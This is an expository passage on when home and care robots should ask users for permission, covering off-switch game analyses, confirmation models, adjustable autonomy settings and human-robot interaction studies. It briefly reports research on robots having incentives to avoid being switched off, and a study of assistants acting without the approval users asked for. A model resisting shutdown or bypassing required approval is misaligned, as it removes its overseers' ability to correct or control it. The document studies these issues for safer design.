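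In the tablet example, if the robot acts without asking, the average value is 0.98 × 40 − 0.02 × 600 = 27.2 minutes. If it waits for an owner who never makes a mistake, the average is 0.98 × 40 = 39.2 minutes. Her knowledge adds 12 minutes on average, even though the robot was already 98% sure.

Human error reduces this gain. Suppose the owner catches 80% of bad plans and refuses 5% of good ones, as in the table. The average value of waiting falls to 34.8 minutes, which is still 7.6 minutes more than acting without asking. The asking rule gives the same gain before subtracting anything for the interruption. But if she answered at random, waiting would be worth only 13.6 minutes, half as much as acting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

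They also derive a general formula for the case where the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S measures how much the person's chance of allowing an action rises with its value to her. C is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the robot's expected loss if her refusals had nothing to do with the action. So waiting is most useful when the robot is very unsure and the person's answers depend strongly on whether the action is good for her.

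If a robot is certain it knows what its user wants, it has nothing to learn from her answer, so any chance that she will answer wrongly is a reason not to wait for her permission. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a robot as having less incentive to let its user switch it off when it is too certain of her wishes and knows she is irrational. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it then can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when it was as uncertain as its actual knowledge justified.

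The result also rests on other assumptions. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines three: that the game lasts one round, that the person is rational, and that answering takes her no effort. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the game, in which a robot tries to help someone whose wishes it doesn't fully know. Over several rounds, a robot that she switches off also loses later chances to learn and help, which gives it a reason to avoid being off. And if answering takes effort, a robot serving her interests should sometimes water the plants without asking.

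The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code that matches the system has a payoff of +3 on the old system and +5 on the new. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, with a payoff of −1, while new code on the old system crashes the computer, with a payoff of −5.

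Suppose the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?" without telling the user which code it has. Her best policy is to say yes if she has the new system and no otherwise, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So always asking isn't the best policy, even when the user is perfectly rational and answering doesn't reduce the payoff.

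That depends on the assistant withholding what it knows. If it told her which code it had, she could decide correctly every time and the average would rise to 2, which is a strong argument for putting the reason in the request. But Garber and colleagues also show that with limited communication, the robot's best policy can be to defer to the person less often, so telling her slightly more doesn't guarantee that the robot will ask more.

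### Asking twice

If people make mistakes when they answer, the robot could ask again. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) models a robot that tries to keep as many goals as possible within people's reach, without guessing which goal they have. As a result, the robot sometimes asks for confirmation before it obeys.

In this model, a person wants the robot to do either A or B. She gives an order, and the robot asks her to confirm it a fixed number of times. At each step she has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer. If all her answers agree, the robot obeys. Otherwise, she has to start again. A result is worth 1% less to her for every step she waits. With these numbers, the robot asks her to confirm the order twice before it obeys.

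*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) counts her impatience from the beginning. The 2025 version counted it only when she had to start again, so the first round of questions carried no penalty. The robot now asks back only once. The table shows the scores from their formulas, where 1 is the best possible, and how often she eventually gets the wrong result.

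| Times the robot asks back | Score, 2025 version | Score, 2026 version | Wrong result in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.984 | **0.964** | 1.2% |
| 2 | **0.988** | 0.958 | 0.14% |
| 3 | 0.980 | 0.941 | 0.02% |

In both versions, most of the benefit comes from the first confirmation. The second barely changes the score, so a small correction to the model was enough to remove it. A very impatient person would get no confirmation questions. In the 2026 version, as the person's error rate increases, the number of questions rises and then falls, because someone who makes many mistakes will often fail to confirm an order that was correct.

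Heitzig and Potham give a further reason for a robot to delay an irreversible action. Once the robot has acted, it is too late for the person to change her mind, so each question gives her a little more time to do so. This applies to the tablet, although in that case the robot was proposing the action itself rather than following an order.

The model's least realistic assumption is that every answer has an independent 10% chance of error. If the owner misread the label the first time, she will probably misread it again. If she taps "yes" by habit, she will do so each time. When later answers always repeat the first, the error rate stays at 10% no matter how often the robot asks. A second question is more useful if it checks something different, such as whether anyone has given him a tablet since breakfast.

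### Choosing the moment

How much a robot's question disrupts people depends partly on when the robot asks. Terashima and colleagues summarise an experiment by Bailey and colleagues that interrupted people working on a computer either during a task or at a natural break. When interrupted during the task, they took longer, made more errors, and felt more discomfort and anxiety. In a study by Mannem and colleagues, a robot asked human teammates questions while they worked. The timing and content of the questions and how close the robot was all affected performance, and people rated robots that interrupted them as less usable.

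If the husband's tablet can wait half an hour, the robot could delay its question until the owner finishes her phone call. It would need a way to tell that she is on the phone and a deadline for asking, even if the call hasn't ended.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, the study in which people supervised a walking robot while checking photo labels, tested whether a robot could learn when a request is worthwhile. The 20 participants each did three ten-minute sessions. In one session the robot sent no alerts. In another it followed fixed rules, such as sending an alert if it had moved less than four centimetres in over twelve seconds. In the third it used a policy learned from 134 simulated runs. The policy was trained to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would add, which are similar to p and q in the asking rule.

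| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts that led to help and then progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

With the learned policy, the robot interrupted people less yet explored more, and people found the work less demanding. The differences in trust were not statistically significant, and people rated the two kinds of alert as about equally useful. So a better policy for asking may improve the work without making people trust the robot more. The researchers suggest that an advantage of fixed rules is that they match what people can see for themselves, such as a robot standing still.

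These were requests for help with navigation. A robot that needs help has usually stopped making progress, so its supervisor can often see the problem, and ignoring an alert mostly wastes time. A robot asking permission to hand over a tablet looks the same whether the tablet is right or wrong. Such a robot would also be much harder to train, because it would need many examples of rare mistakes, which nobody would want to collect with real medicine.

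Grouping questions can also reduce interruptions. In a second online test, Kwon and colleagues had 20 people do other work while a simulated robot searched for an object. In one version, the robot asked three yes/no questions about a minute apart. In the other, it asked nothing for nearly three minutes, then asked all three within seconds of each other. Fourteen of the 20 preferred the grouped questions, and 12 answered them faster. This is weak evidence, because a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would happen about one time in nine even if people had no real preference. The participants were also young adults who had responded to announcements shared with the researchers' colleagues and acquaintances.

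Grouping permission requests would only work for tasks that the robot can plan ahead and delay until it can ask about them together. At breakfast, it could ask about the day's vacuuming, laundry and plant watering. It should probably ask about medicine separately, because an owner who sees one dose listed with five routine tasks may well approve all six with a single tap.

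## Letting users set how often the robot checks with them

People may disagree about whether a robot that asks too often is worse than one that asks too rarely, so a designer can let users choose how often it asks. Users set a reassurance level, a threshold that determines which tasks need their agreement and which the robot does alone.

Researchers write about adjustable autonomy, levels of automation, or policies, which are rules limiting what a system may do; "reassurance level" isn't a standard term. *Toward trustworthy adjustable autonomy in KAoS* describes policies that can change during use, so that a system has as much useful freedom as trust allows. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 papers on robots whose autonomy changes during operation. Thirty of those papers defined the idea, using six different names. Some authors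 say "adjustable" when a person makes the change and "adaptive" when the robot does, but others use the words interchangeably.

### Five settings and one day

Suppose the medicine robot does 20 routine tasks a day and also gives the owner's husband his tablet. The table shows five possible settings.

| Setting | What the owner hears in a day | If her husband has already had his tablet |
|---|---|---|
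| Always ask | 21 questions | She can say no |
| Ask about risky tasks | 1 question | She can say no |
| Announce, then act unless she objects | 21 announcements | She can object if she hears in time |
| Report afterwards | 21 reports | She finds out once he has swallowed a second one |
| Stay silent | Nothing, unless she asks | She may never find out |

One day she gives him a tablet from the spare strip at eight, and at eleven she leaves for the cinema.

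Under "always ask", the robot asks her at nine whether to give him his tablet, and she says no. By half past ten it has also asked about the curtains, the dishwasher, the laundry and the bins, and she has said yes each time. At noon a supermarket order arrives, and the robot asks whether to put the frozen food away. Her phone is off, so the robot leaves the food out, and the peas have thawed by the time she gets home.

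Under the "report afterwards" setting, the robot gives him a second tablet at nine and tells her a minute later, so she spends the morning on the phone to the doctor and misses the film. At noon it puts the frozen food straight into the freezer, but that probably does little to make up for her morning.

"Ask about risky tasks" would have handled both events, provided that she and the robot agree on what is risky.

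### What a user can set

The simplest control is a single dial. Turning it up makes the robot assign a larger time penalty to each interruption, so it asks about fewer tasks. But one dial can't always express what the user wants. With the earlier numbers, the robot asks about the tablet if the penalty is below 7.6 minutes, and about the valuable orchid if it is below 8.9. If she is tired of questions about the orchid and turns the dial up until they stop, the robot will already have stopped asking about the tablet.

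She therefore needs separate settings for at least some tasks. She might also want settings based on:

- risk, such as "ask before anything you can't undo"
- room, such as "stay out of the bathroom"
- person, such as "ask me before you hand my husband anything"
- time of day, such as "no questions before eight".

The more settings users have, the more likely it is that two will conflict. Suppose a user tells the robot to ask her before giving her husband medication, and not to disturb her before eight. If he needs a tablet at seven, the robot could give it without asking or wait and let the dose be late, and her instructions don't make clear which she would prefer. The robot should point out the conflict when she enters the second rule, while she is awake to resolve it.

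A control with fewer settings is easier to understand. Olatunji and colleagues describe tests of assistive robots with only two modes, low and high autonomy, both of which kept the person involved. Older adults completed the tasks successfully in both modes.

### Would one good setting do for everyone?

Letting users choose a setting makes more sense if no single one suits everybody. In *When Should Robots Intervene?*, Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared two strategies for deciding when a robot should step in and found no clear favourite. Their 32 volunteers, none of whom worked at a hospital, played a nurse collecting food, drinks and pills for a patient in a mock hospital storeroom. Each did the task twice. In one version, the robot followed them around and offered help when they moved or turned. In the other, it kept its distance and stepped in mainly when they spoke to it, turned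 towards it or reached a point where they would probably need help.

Fourteen people preferred the constant helper, 15 preferred the restrained one and three had no preference, even though participants rated the constant helper as clearly more intrusive (2.9 out of 5, compared with 1.9). People who preferred the constant helper admitted that it was intrusive but liked the company in an unfamiliar place. Participants reported feeling less supported and more isolated with the restrained robot. A designer who chose the less intrusive robot for everyone would therefore have given nearly half of these people the one they liked less.

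The experiment varied how often a robot offered help. It didn't test permission requests, and participants couldn't adjust the robot. An even split could mean that people have firm and opposite tastes, or that most of them hardly cared and chose almost at random. Asking the same people again after another session would help show which explanation is right.

### Defaults and disagreements

Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, use "customisation" for changes that users specify themselves. Users can see what they have changed and why the robot behaves differently. But customisation takes effort and disadvantages people who lack the time, confidence or technical knowledge to do it well. Users typically customise a robot when they first use it, which is when they know least about how it behaves.

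Users who never open the settings menu keep the default the manufacturer chose. A default of "always ask" could, within the first week, teach new owners to tap "yes" without reading, even though it seems cautious. For a medicine robot, "ask about risky tasks" is probably a better default, with medicine already on the list of risky tasks.

Designers must also decide who may change the setting. Suppose the owner wants the robot to ask her about her husband's tablets, but their daughter wants it to act first and report afterwards, because her father misses a dose whenever her mother is out. If the robot follows whoever changed the setting last, the owner may expect a question that never comes. If it follows the stricter setting, the daughter could set everything to "ask" and leave her mother to answer all the questions.

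A workable rule might be that anyone in the family can make a setting stricter, but only one named person can loosen it, and everyone affected hears about each change. The named person should normally be whoever answers the robot's questions. The husband should be able to refuse a tablet under any setting, because he is the one taking it.

Care home staff face the same problem at every change of shift. If the night nurse switches the robot to "report afterwards" and goes home, the day nurse may take its silence to mean that nobody has had any medicine. The robot could return to the agreed setting when the shift ends, or show the change until the next nurse accepts it.

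### The settings on one home robot

NEO is a humanoid home robot that its maker, 1X, sells for $20,000 or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected it to reach American homes in late 2026. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, explained at its launch that owners give it a list of chores and say when to do them. The robot works autonomously by default, according to 1X's product page, *NEO Home Robot*. If it doesn't know a chore, the owner can schedule a 1X employee, called an Expert, to guide it remotely. The owner can also watch the robot through an app or steer it from elsewhere.

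The Jerusalem Post reports that owners decide when a remote operator may take control and for which tasks, and can block any control they haven't approved. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that the robot's ears light up blue when an operator has permission to take over, so people in the room at least know that a stranger may be looking at them.

Owners can also mark no-go zones, but reports differ on what these do. The Robot Report describes them as places where the robot will never go. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes them as places, such as bedrooms, that the robot may not enter while under remote control. If the narrower description is right, a robot working by itself could still enter a bedroom marked as a no-go zone. An owner worried about strangers seeing her undressed might accept that, while one worried about the robot knocking over a lamp would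 not.

In these reports, owners are mainly approving a human operator to drive the robot, not an action the robot has chosen. An owner who schedules laundry for two o'clock approves the chore in advance, but that leaves open whether NEO should ask when it finds a silk blouse in the basket.

Strict settings may also make the robot less useful. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes privacy as a sliding scale, with NEO working better the more data its owner gives up. 1X, which chooses the default settings, therefore has its own reason to prefer loose ones.

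### Settings that change over time

A setting can stop suiting a user over time. Reinmund and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps older adults with their medication. Some people need only a spoken reminder, but someone with dementia may need much more help, and a person's condition can get worse. The setting then has to change, whether through the user, a fixed rule or the robot's own judgement.

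If only users can change how often the robot checks with them, they know what to expect, but they may never adjust the setting. The husband's robot could go on reminding him about his tablet long after he has stopped acting on reminders. An occasional prompt to review the settings would help, though it would add one more question.

A progressive setting lets the robot ask less often as it proves reliable, much as some workers want a robot's autonomy to grow with experience. But a lucky run can have the same effect. Suppose the robot may stop asking about the tablet after 30 correct proposals in a row. If it is wrong on one morning in fifty, it has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of getting its first 30 proposals right. If it fails the first time, it can keep trying, so it will eventually pass without having improved.

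A safer test would take much longer. With the earlier numbers, asking about the tablet stops being worthwhile when the robot is wrong less than about 0.62% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is that low, the robot would need about 480 correct mornings in a row, or nearly 16 months. Even that record could miss errors, because a wrong tablet may count as a success if the owner approves it by habit. Successes at vacuuming shouldn't count towards the record.

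With an adaptive setting, the robot itself changes how often it asks, and it might learn from her answers. She says yes to the tablet on 49 mornings out of 50, so the robot could conclude that she no longer wants to be asked, even though she requested the question for the one morning when she would say no. Once the robot stops asking, she has no more chances to say no, so nothing contradicts its conclusion. Andriella and colleagues warn that a robot's model of its user can become hard to correct in this way. They add that a system may count giving users less to do as a success, even if they are losing control.

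A user will also find a robot hard to predict if it decides for itself when to check with her. If she hears nothing from it, it may have decided not to interrupt her, or it may be stuck.

Software cannot yet reliably guess how much freedom a user wants to give it. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models as assistants to simulated users, who wanted to approve some tasks and leave others entirely to the assistant. The best model, Claude Opus 5, acted with the level of freedom the user preferred only about 52% of the time. Newer models may do better.

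As a compromise, the robot could suggest looser settings and let the user decide. For example, it might ask, "You have said yes to watering the ferns 60 times. Shall I stop asking?" It could make a setting stricter without permission, as long as it tells the user. Andriella and colleagues point out that involving people at such moments can protect their autonomy, but it slows the robot down, and people's answers may contradict each other.

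Nobody has good evidence on which approach works best over months in a home. In Reinmund and colleagues' sample, most studies took place in simulations or artificial test areas, and participants were often students or members of the research team. Only one paper surveyed older adults about a social robot whose autonomy changed automatically or at their request.

### When the system ignores the setting

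Oh and colleagues also studied what happens to trust when a software assistant, rather than a robot, acts without the approval its user asked for. Thirty students and professionals read records of what software assistants did and imagined being the user. In one record, the user takes a language class and tells the assistant always to get confirmation before adding a review session to her calendar. On day 2 it asks first. On day 4 it adds a session without asking, then reports it. The session fits her calendar and causes no problems.

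Across the records, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an assistant stopped following the user's wishes, and rose by only 1.27 when it went back to following them. In one sequence, trust started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43 after the assistant lapsed and then followed the user's wishes again. People trusted the assistant less than at the start even though they rated its last action as highly appropriate (4.71).

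Participants also chose between an assistant that followed the user's wishes about asking for approval but did slightly incomplete work and one that ignored those wishes but did complete work. When the user wanted to approve actions first, participants chose the assistant that asked in 68.3% of comparisons. When the user had told the assistant to go ahead alone, they chose the one that did so in only 15.0%. In the rest, they chose the assistant that asked an unnecessary question but did complete work.

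The flaws were small, such as one missing translation in a set of study notes, and people might not accept larger ones in exchange for an assistant that asks first. A calendar entry is also easy to delete, so trust in a medicine robot may fall by a different amount. Still, the results suggest that a robot should ask when it is unsure which setting applies, though it can't keep asking indefinitely. One participant stopped trusting an assistant that asked for approval twice more after the user told it not to.

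## What people want from robots at home and in care

Whether people want to make a decision themselves or leave it to a robot depends on the task. In one experiment with a real robot, 84% of people preferred to choose the time of a doctor's appointment themselves, but 78% preferred to let the robot find its own way to the living room with a box of biscuits.

### Four tasks, with and without direction

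In *How does peoples’ perception of control depend on the criticality*, Chanseau, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with 50 people in a British house that the University of Hertfordshire had turned into a smart home. The participants were 19 to 80 years old, and most had little or no experience with robots. The robot, Sunflower, had a wheeled base, a tray and a tablet screen. It drove itself, but an experimenter in the bedroom watched through cameras and controlled its messages, tray and dance moves. Participants did each of four tasks twice in a row, once directing the robot and once letting it decide. Half directed it first.

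| Task | When the robot decided | When the person directed | Preferred directing | Preferred the robot deciding | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a Lego figure | It showed the next step once the person had finished | It showed the next step when the person said "next" | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Booking a blood test | It picked a free slot and put it in the diary | It offered several slots and reminder times | 84% | 12% | 4% |
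| Dancing | It answered each move with a different one | It copied each move | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| Carrying biscuits | It drove to the living room once loaded | It followed spoken commands such as "left" and "stop" | 16% | 78% | 6% |

The paper gives two conflicting versions of the biscuit result. An early passage reports that 78% preferred to steer the robot and 16% preferred it to go alone. But the reasons it gives for the 16% are that they kept control and, in one man's case, that he wanted the biscuits on a different table. Those are reasons for steering. The detailed results for this task, the discussion and the abstract all report that most people preferred the robot to go alone, as does Chanseau's thesis, *How People’s Perception on Degree of Control Influences Human-Robot Interaction* (2019). The early passage has almost certainly swapped the two labels. (The detailed results give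 18% for steering, but then the total would be 102%, so the table uses 16%.)

The researchers called all four directed versions "semi-autonomous", although each gave people a different kind of control: over the timing of the Lego instructions, the choice of appointment from a list, the dance moves, and the steering in the biscuit task. The robot never proposed one action and waited for a yes or no, so the experiment didn't test permission requests. For the appointment, a permission request might have been "I have found a slot on Tuesday at ten. Shall I book it?" People may well have liked that less than the list because it would have shown them only one option, and some explained that they wanted to decide "based on the options available".

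An earlier experiment by the same group, in 2016, came closer to testing permission. A companion robot either started a cleaning robot by itself, started it after the user acknowledged this, or sent the user to start it. People preferred the robot to start it without acknowledgement. This fits the asking rule, since cleaning at the wrong moment does little harm.

In the 2016 experiment, people who were more controlling by nature also tended to want the robot to be more autonomous. This seems backwards and may have been a chance result. In 2019 the group gave people a standard questionnaire on how much they like to be in control in everyday life, and the answers didn't predict which version they preferred in any of the four tasks.

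### Deciding is different from steering

In all four tasks, people felt more in control when they directed the robot. Most still gave up that control because the robot was faster alone and needed less effort from them. Several said it was more comfortable not to "micromanage" it.

Participants felt very differently about the appointment. Some felt infantilised when the robot chose the time for them. It had booked the first free slot in their diary, but a diary doesn't show that its owner hoped to keep Tuesday free. To prevent this, people would have had to enter every vague plan in advance, which is more work than choosing a slot.

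Chanseau and colleagues conclude that people want the final say in critical tasks that mainly involve thinking, but would rather leave critical physical tasks to the robot. But they used only one task of each type, so other differences between the tasks could explain the result equally well.

One such difference is the stage at which the person took part. Choosing an appointment is part of selecting an action, while telling a robot to turn left is part of carrying one out. People may want to decide what happens without having to help carry it out. The man who wanted his biscuits on the other table could have made that decision just by naming the table.

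The steering also worked badly. The experimenter had to relay each command, which caused a delay, and the navigation software sometimes used a more efficient route than the one requested. If someone said "right", the robot might turn left first. Some participants thought they had confused it. More people might have steered if the robot had followed commands promptly.

Steering the robot matters more to people who can't easily fetch things themselves. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) had ten people with spinal cord injuries use a robot arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. According to an earlier report on the same study, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues' *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, the researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group moved the gripper with separate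 commands for each direction and rotation. The other clicked on an object in a camera picture, and the arm reached for and grasped it. Both groups had to pick up six everyday objects from two shelves.

The two groups took about the same time. People who only had to click made significantly less effort, but they weren't correspondingly more satisfied. This is surprising if people simply dislike steering, but the study's design suggests possible reasons. Each person used only one version, so those who clicked couldn't compare it with the work of steering. The satisfaction questionnaire asked how the arm affected people's competence, adaptability and self-esteem, and the group that steered had reason to be proud because they became much faster over the three weeks. With only ten people, the study could also have missed a real difference.

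Even the "autonomous" arm left the choice of object to the user, so this study can't show how users would have felt about letting the robot choose what to fetch.

### How much does a person eating want to decide?

The same question comes up when a robot feeds someone, because each bite involves several small decisions. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) tested a robot arm that fed pieces of fruit to ten people with limited mobility. The person always chose the fruit. In the low-autonomy version, the robot then asked whether to spear it straight down or at an angle, asked how to bring it to the person's mouth, and waited for a command to approach. In each of three other versions, the robot took over one of these steps. In one, it decided when to approach by watching for an open mouth.

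The researchers found no statistically significant preference between these versions. People thought the low-autonomy version took more effort than a fully autonomous one they had tried earlier, but having the robot take over a single step didn't noticeably help, probably because they still had to handle the other two. Another eight people with impairments watched videos of an actor using the robot, and their ratings showed no significant difference either.

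In groups this small, even a fairly strong preference could fail to produce a statistically significant difference. The comparison also favored human decisions, because the researchers set up the arm so that whichever method the person chose would work, and they added deliberate mistakes to some of the trials in which the robot chose.

One participant disliked going step by step and wanted to give a single command and let the robot decide everything except its speed. Another preferred the robot to act alone but ask how to proceed if it failed to pick something up. The second approach would avoid most of the questions without leaving the person stuck, provided the robot could detect that it had failed.

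The six participants with the most severe impairments gave significantly higher scores than the other four on the questions about autonomy, and they also rated the robot as more useful. One participant had a robot arm at home with no autonomous functions. He estimated that using it to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth would take about 45 minutes, whereas a trial in the study took a minute and a half on average. Without a robot that makes some decisions, someone in his position would usually need another person to feed him.

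People preferred to speak to the robot when they ate alone. When they ate with a caregiver, they rated pressing buttons on a screen higher on most questions, and one person said that the voice system interrupted the conversation. So a robot that asks questions aloud may annoy people when they have company, even if they like it when they are alone.

### A robot you taught and a robot a stranger steers

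Besides the user and the robot itself, a company may control what the robot does by writing its program or employing someone to steer it, as 1X does for some chores. To study how this affects users' sense of agency, Yang and colleagues showed 21 people a 90-second video of a household robot and descriptions of four versions of it, then asked them to imagine using each one.

The score for sense of agency ran from 1 to 5. The researchers fitted a statistical model that starts from a robot the user steers, at 3.365, and adds or subtracts a number for each change:

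- −0.865 if the robot acts autonomously
- −1.996 if a third party programs or steers it
- +0.980 if both are true.

The table adds these up for the four robots.

| Robot | Calculation | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| The user steers it | 3.365 | 3.4 |
| The user taught it, and it acts alone | 3.365 − 0.865 | 2.5 |
| The manufacturer programmed it, and it acts alone | 3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 | 1.5 |
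| A professional operator steers it remotely | 3.365 − 1.996 | 1.4 |

The last number in the list, the interaction, accounts for the overlap between the two losses. Without it, the manufacturer's robot would score 0.5, below the bottom of the scale. Once somebody else is in charge, people have little sense of agency left to lose, so it makes almost no difference whether an operator or a program makes the decisions. The researchers found no significant difference between the two lowest-scoring robots.

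The robot that the user taught did much better than the manufacturer's. The robot the user steered scored 2.4 points above the minimum of 1. The taught robot scored 1.5 points above the minimum, or 63% as much, while the manufacturer's scored only 0.5 above it, or 20%. The taught robot and the manufacturer's both acted alone, so autonomy can't explain the gap between them. But the taught robot's score of 2.5 is still below the middle of the scale, and even the steered robot scored only slightly above the middle.

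Yang and colleagues conclude that third-party involvement reduces users' sense of agency more than autonomy does. This is clearly true when an operator steers the robot, which lowers sense of agency by 2.0 points. When the robot acts alone, sense of agency is only 1.0 point lower (−1.996 + 0.980) if the robot follows the manufacturer's program instead of the user's teaching. That is hardly more than the 0.9 points lost by letting the robot act alone, and a study of 21 people is too small to show which of these two effects is larger.

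How much of the benefit came from teaching is also unclear. The description of the taught robot included a controller that let the user take over if the robot's behaviour was unsatisfactory. The manufacturer's robot might start some tasks without a command, and its description mentioned no controller. People may therefore have valued the override, or disliked the robot's initiative, as much as they valued having taught the robot. A version of the manufacturer's robot with a controller would have helped separate these explanations.

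When participants' comments showed that they trusted the third party, the model's estimate was 1.25 points higher, which would bring the remotely operated robot up to 2.6, level with the one the user taught. But more than a third of participants raised concerns about security or trust when they considered letting a robot water the plants or fetch the mail. One concern was that a stranger might see their packages and address.

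A third party can also be someone the user knows. Hofstede, Ipakchian Askari and colleagues (2025), in *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots*, tested a talking tabletop robot with older adults, their relatives and their professional caregivers in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands. The robot stayed in older people's homes for two to six weeks and gave medicine and meal reminders that their caregivers had entered. Most of the older adults were comfortable with it, largely because they trusted the people who had set it up. The caregivers worried more about the camera, the microphone and who could see the data.

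### Do people want more control when more is at stake?

The asking rule implies that a robot should consult people more about tasks where a mistake would be serious. Yang and colleagues found that this is roughly what people want. They described household tasks to the same 21 participants, who rated how serious the consequences could be and ranked the four robots for each task. The researchers analysed six of the tasks and dropped two that had confused people.

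For watering plants and fetching the mail, participants liked both robots that acted alone. More than 90% of those who stressed that these tasks were low-risk ranked one of the two first. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medicine after surgery, the robot that the user steered was overwhelmingly participants' first choice, and the manufacturer's autonomous robot came last. "I only trust myself here," one person wrote. Across the tasks, people wanted more involvement as the risk rose, and more when the helper was a robot than when it was a human.

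Two tasks, feeding the dog and playing a board game with an ill mother while the user was away, fell in between. People most often chose to steer the robot themselves for these tasks, only partly because of the risk. Some thought the mother would feel less lonely with a person at the controls, even a stranger. One compared an operator feeding the dog to a pet sitter. About a fifth of the participants said they distrusted third parties, and all of that group ranked the robot they had taught above the one an operator steered. A safer autonomous robot might not change many minds about the board game, since some people wanted the mother to have human company.

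Chanseau and colleagues found no link between how critical people thought a task was and how much they wanted to direct it. They defined criticality as the importance of carrying out a task "safely, correctly and with attention to detail". On a five-point scale, the median rating was 4 for both the appointment and the biscuits, 3 for the Lego and 2.5 for the dance. Yet 84% wanted to choose the appointment, while 78% wanted to leave the biscuits to the robot.

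In the group's earlier survey, people tended to rate a task as critical if they couldn't easily correct a mistake. Serving biscuits fits that description, because biscuits that have broken on the floor can't be served. But losing a few biscuits is much less serious than an allergic reaction. The university's ethics committee ruled out anything that might endanger participants, and the researchers couldn't use glasses instead of biscuits. The experiment therefore covered a much narrower range of risk than the survey did, and would have missed a link that appears only with serious harm.

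Another difference is that controlling the robot took no effort in the survey. A participant could rank the joystick first for the medicine without having to steer a robot through a doorway while recovering from surgery. In the Robot House, people had to give Sunflower one command after another, and many decided it wasn't worth the effort. A few of Yang and colleagues' participants, however, ranked the steered robot lower because they doubted their ability to control it.

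Both findings could be right if people want more say as the risk rises, but only until having that say becomes too much work. Choosing from a list of appointments is easy and lets people decide something they care about, while steering a robot down a hallway is tedious and decides very little. If so, someone who ranked the joystick first for medicine might be just as happy with a robot that asked before giving the tablet and then drove itself, an option neither study offered.

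Yang and colleagues' sample is another reason for caution, because the participants were not the people most likely to need a robot to fetch their medicine. The study recruited 21 people through one American university. All were between 18 and 34, 18 were women, and few had any daily experience with robots. The participants in the feeding study, who were closer to needing this kind of help, were fairly tolerant of mistakes. On average, they said they could accept the arm failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and making a mistake on the way to their mouth about 25% of the time.

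### A veto, a mute button and a question before moving

Older adults who have tried or watched robots often want the robot to have some freedom, but also want a way to stop it. In *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments*, Olatunji, Shim and colleagues (2025) introduced 12 people aged 60 to 97 to a one-armed mobile robot in a mock home. Ten had a cognitive impairment, a mobility impairment or both. The participants first saw videos of the robot, then watched it help a researcher, and then had it bring them a bottle of water and connect a video call.

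The participants were happy for a robot to clean, recharge itself and look for hazards without being told. They wanted to tell it aloud to fetch things and leave the rest to the robot. They also expected it to notice its own mistakes. But they wanted to remain what the researchers called the "final deciding entity", able to overrule, veto or halt what it did. This is closer to override than to permission requests. It is a weak safeguard for the participants with cognitive impairments because it relies on the person noticing a mistake, and they might not notice a wrong pill.

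The participants' answers describe what they expected to want. A researcher used a game controller to make the robot act as if it obeyed speech, so participants didn't see how often a real speech-controlled robot would need correcting. Eleven of the 12 had never heard of, seen or used any of the kinds of robot on the researchers' questionnaire. Someone who asks for a veto after two and a half hours with a robot may never use it, or use it so often that the robot becomes pointless.

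Hofstede and colleagues tested a robot in people's own homes. It had a "sleep mode" that muted it, which they added after people in an earlier trial objected that older adults couldn't silence the robot themselves. In the later trial, older adults generally felt in control. One Italian participant said, "I am the one who decides when and what to report to the robot". The researchers list the mute function as one reason for this sense of control, along with ease of use and the robot's reliability.

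Everyone in this trial could mute the robot, so there was no comparison group without that function. The researchers also don't report how often people used it. The mute function may have reassured people even if they rarely used it, as the failure button in Terashima and colleagues' restaurant seemed to do.

Muting a robot lets a person control when it speaks but not what it says. Caregivers entered the reminders, and some older adults did not feel in control because they couldn't add appointments themselves or had trouble with the tablet computer. A simpler way to change the schedule would probably have helped them more than the mute button. Also, if the robot is muted when medication is due, it can't give a spoken reminder.

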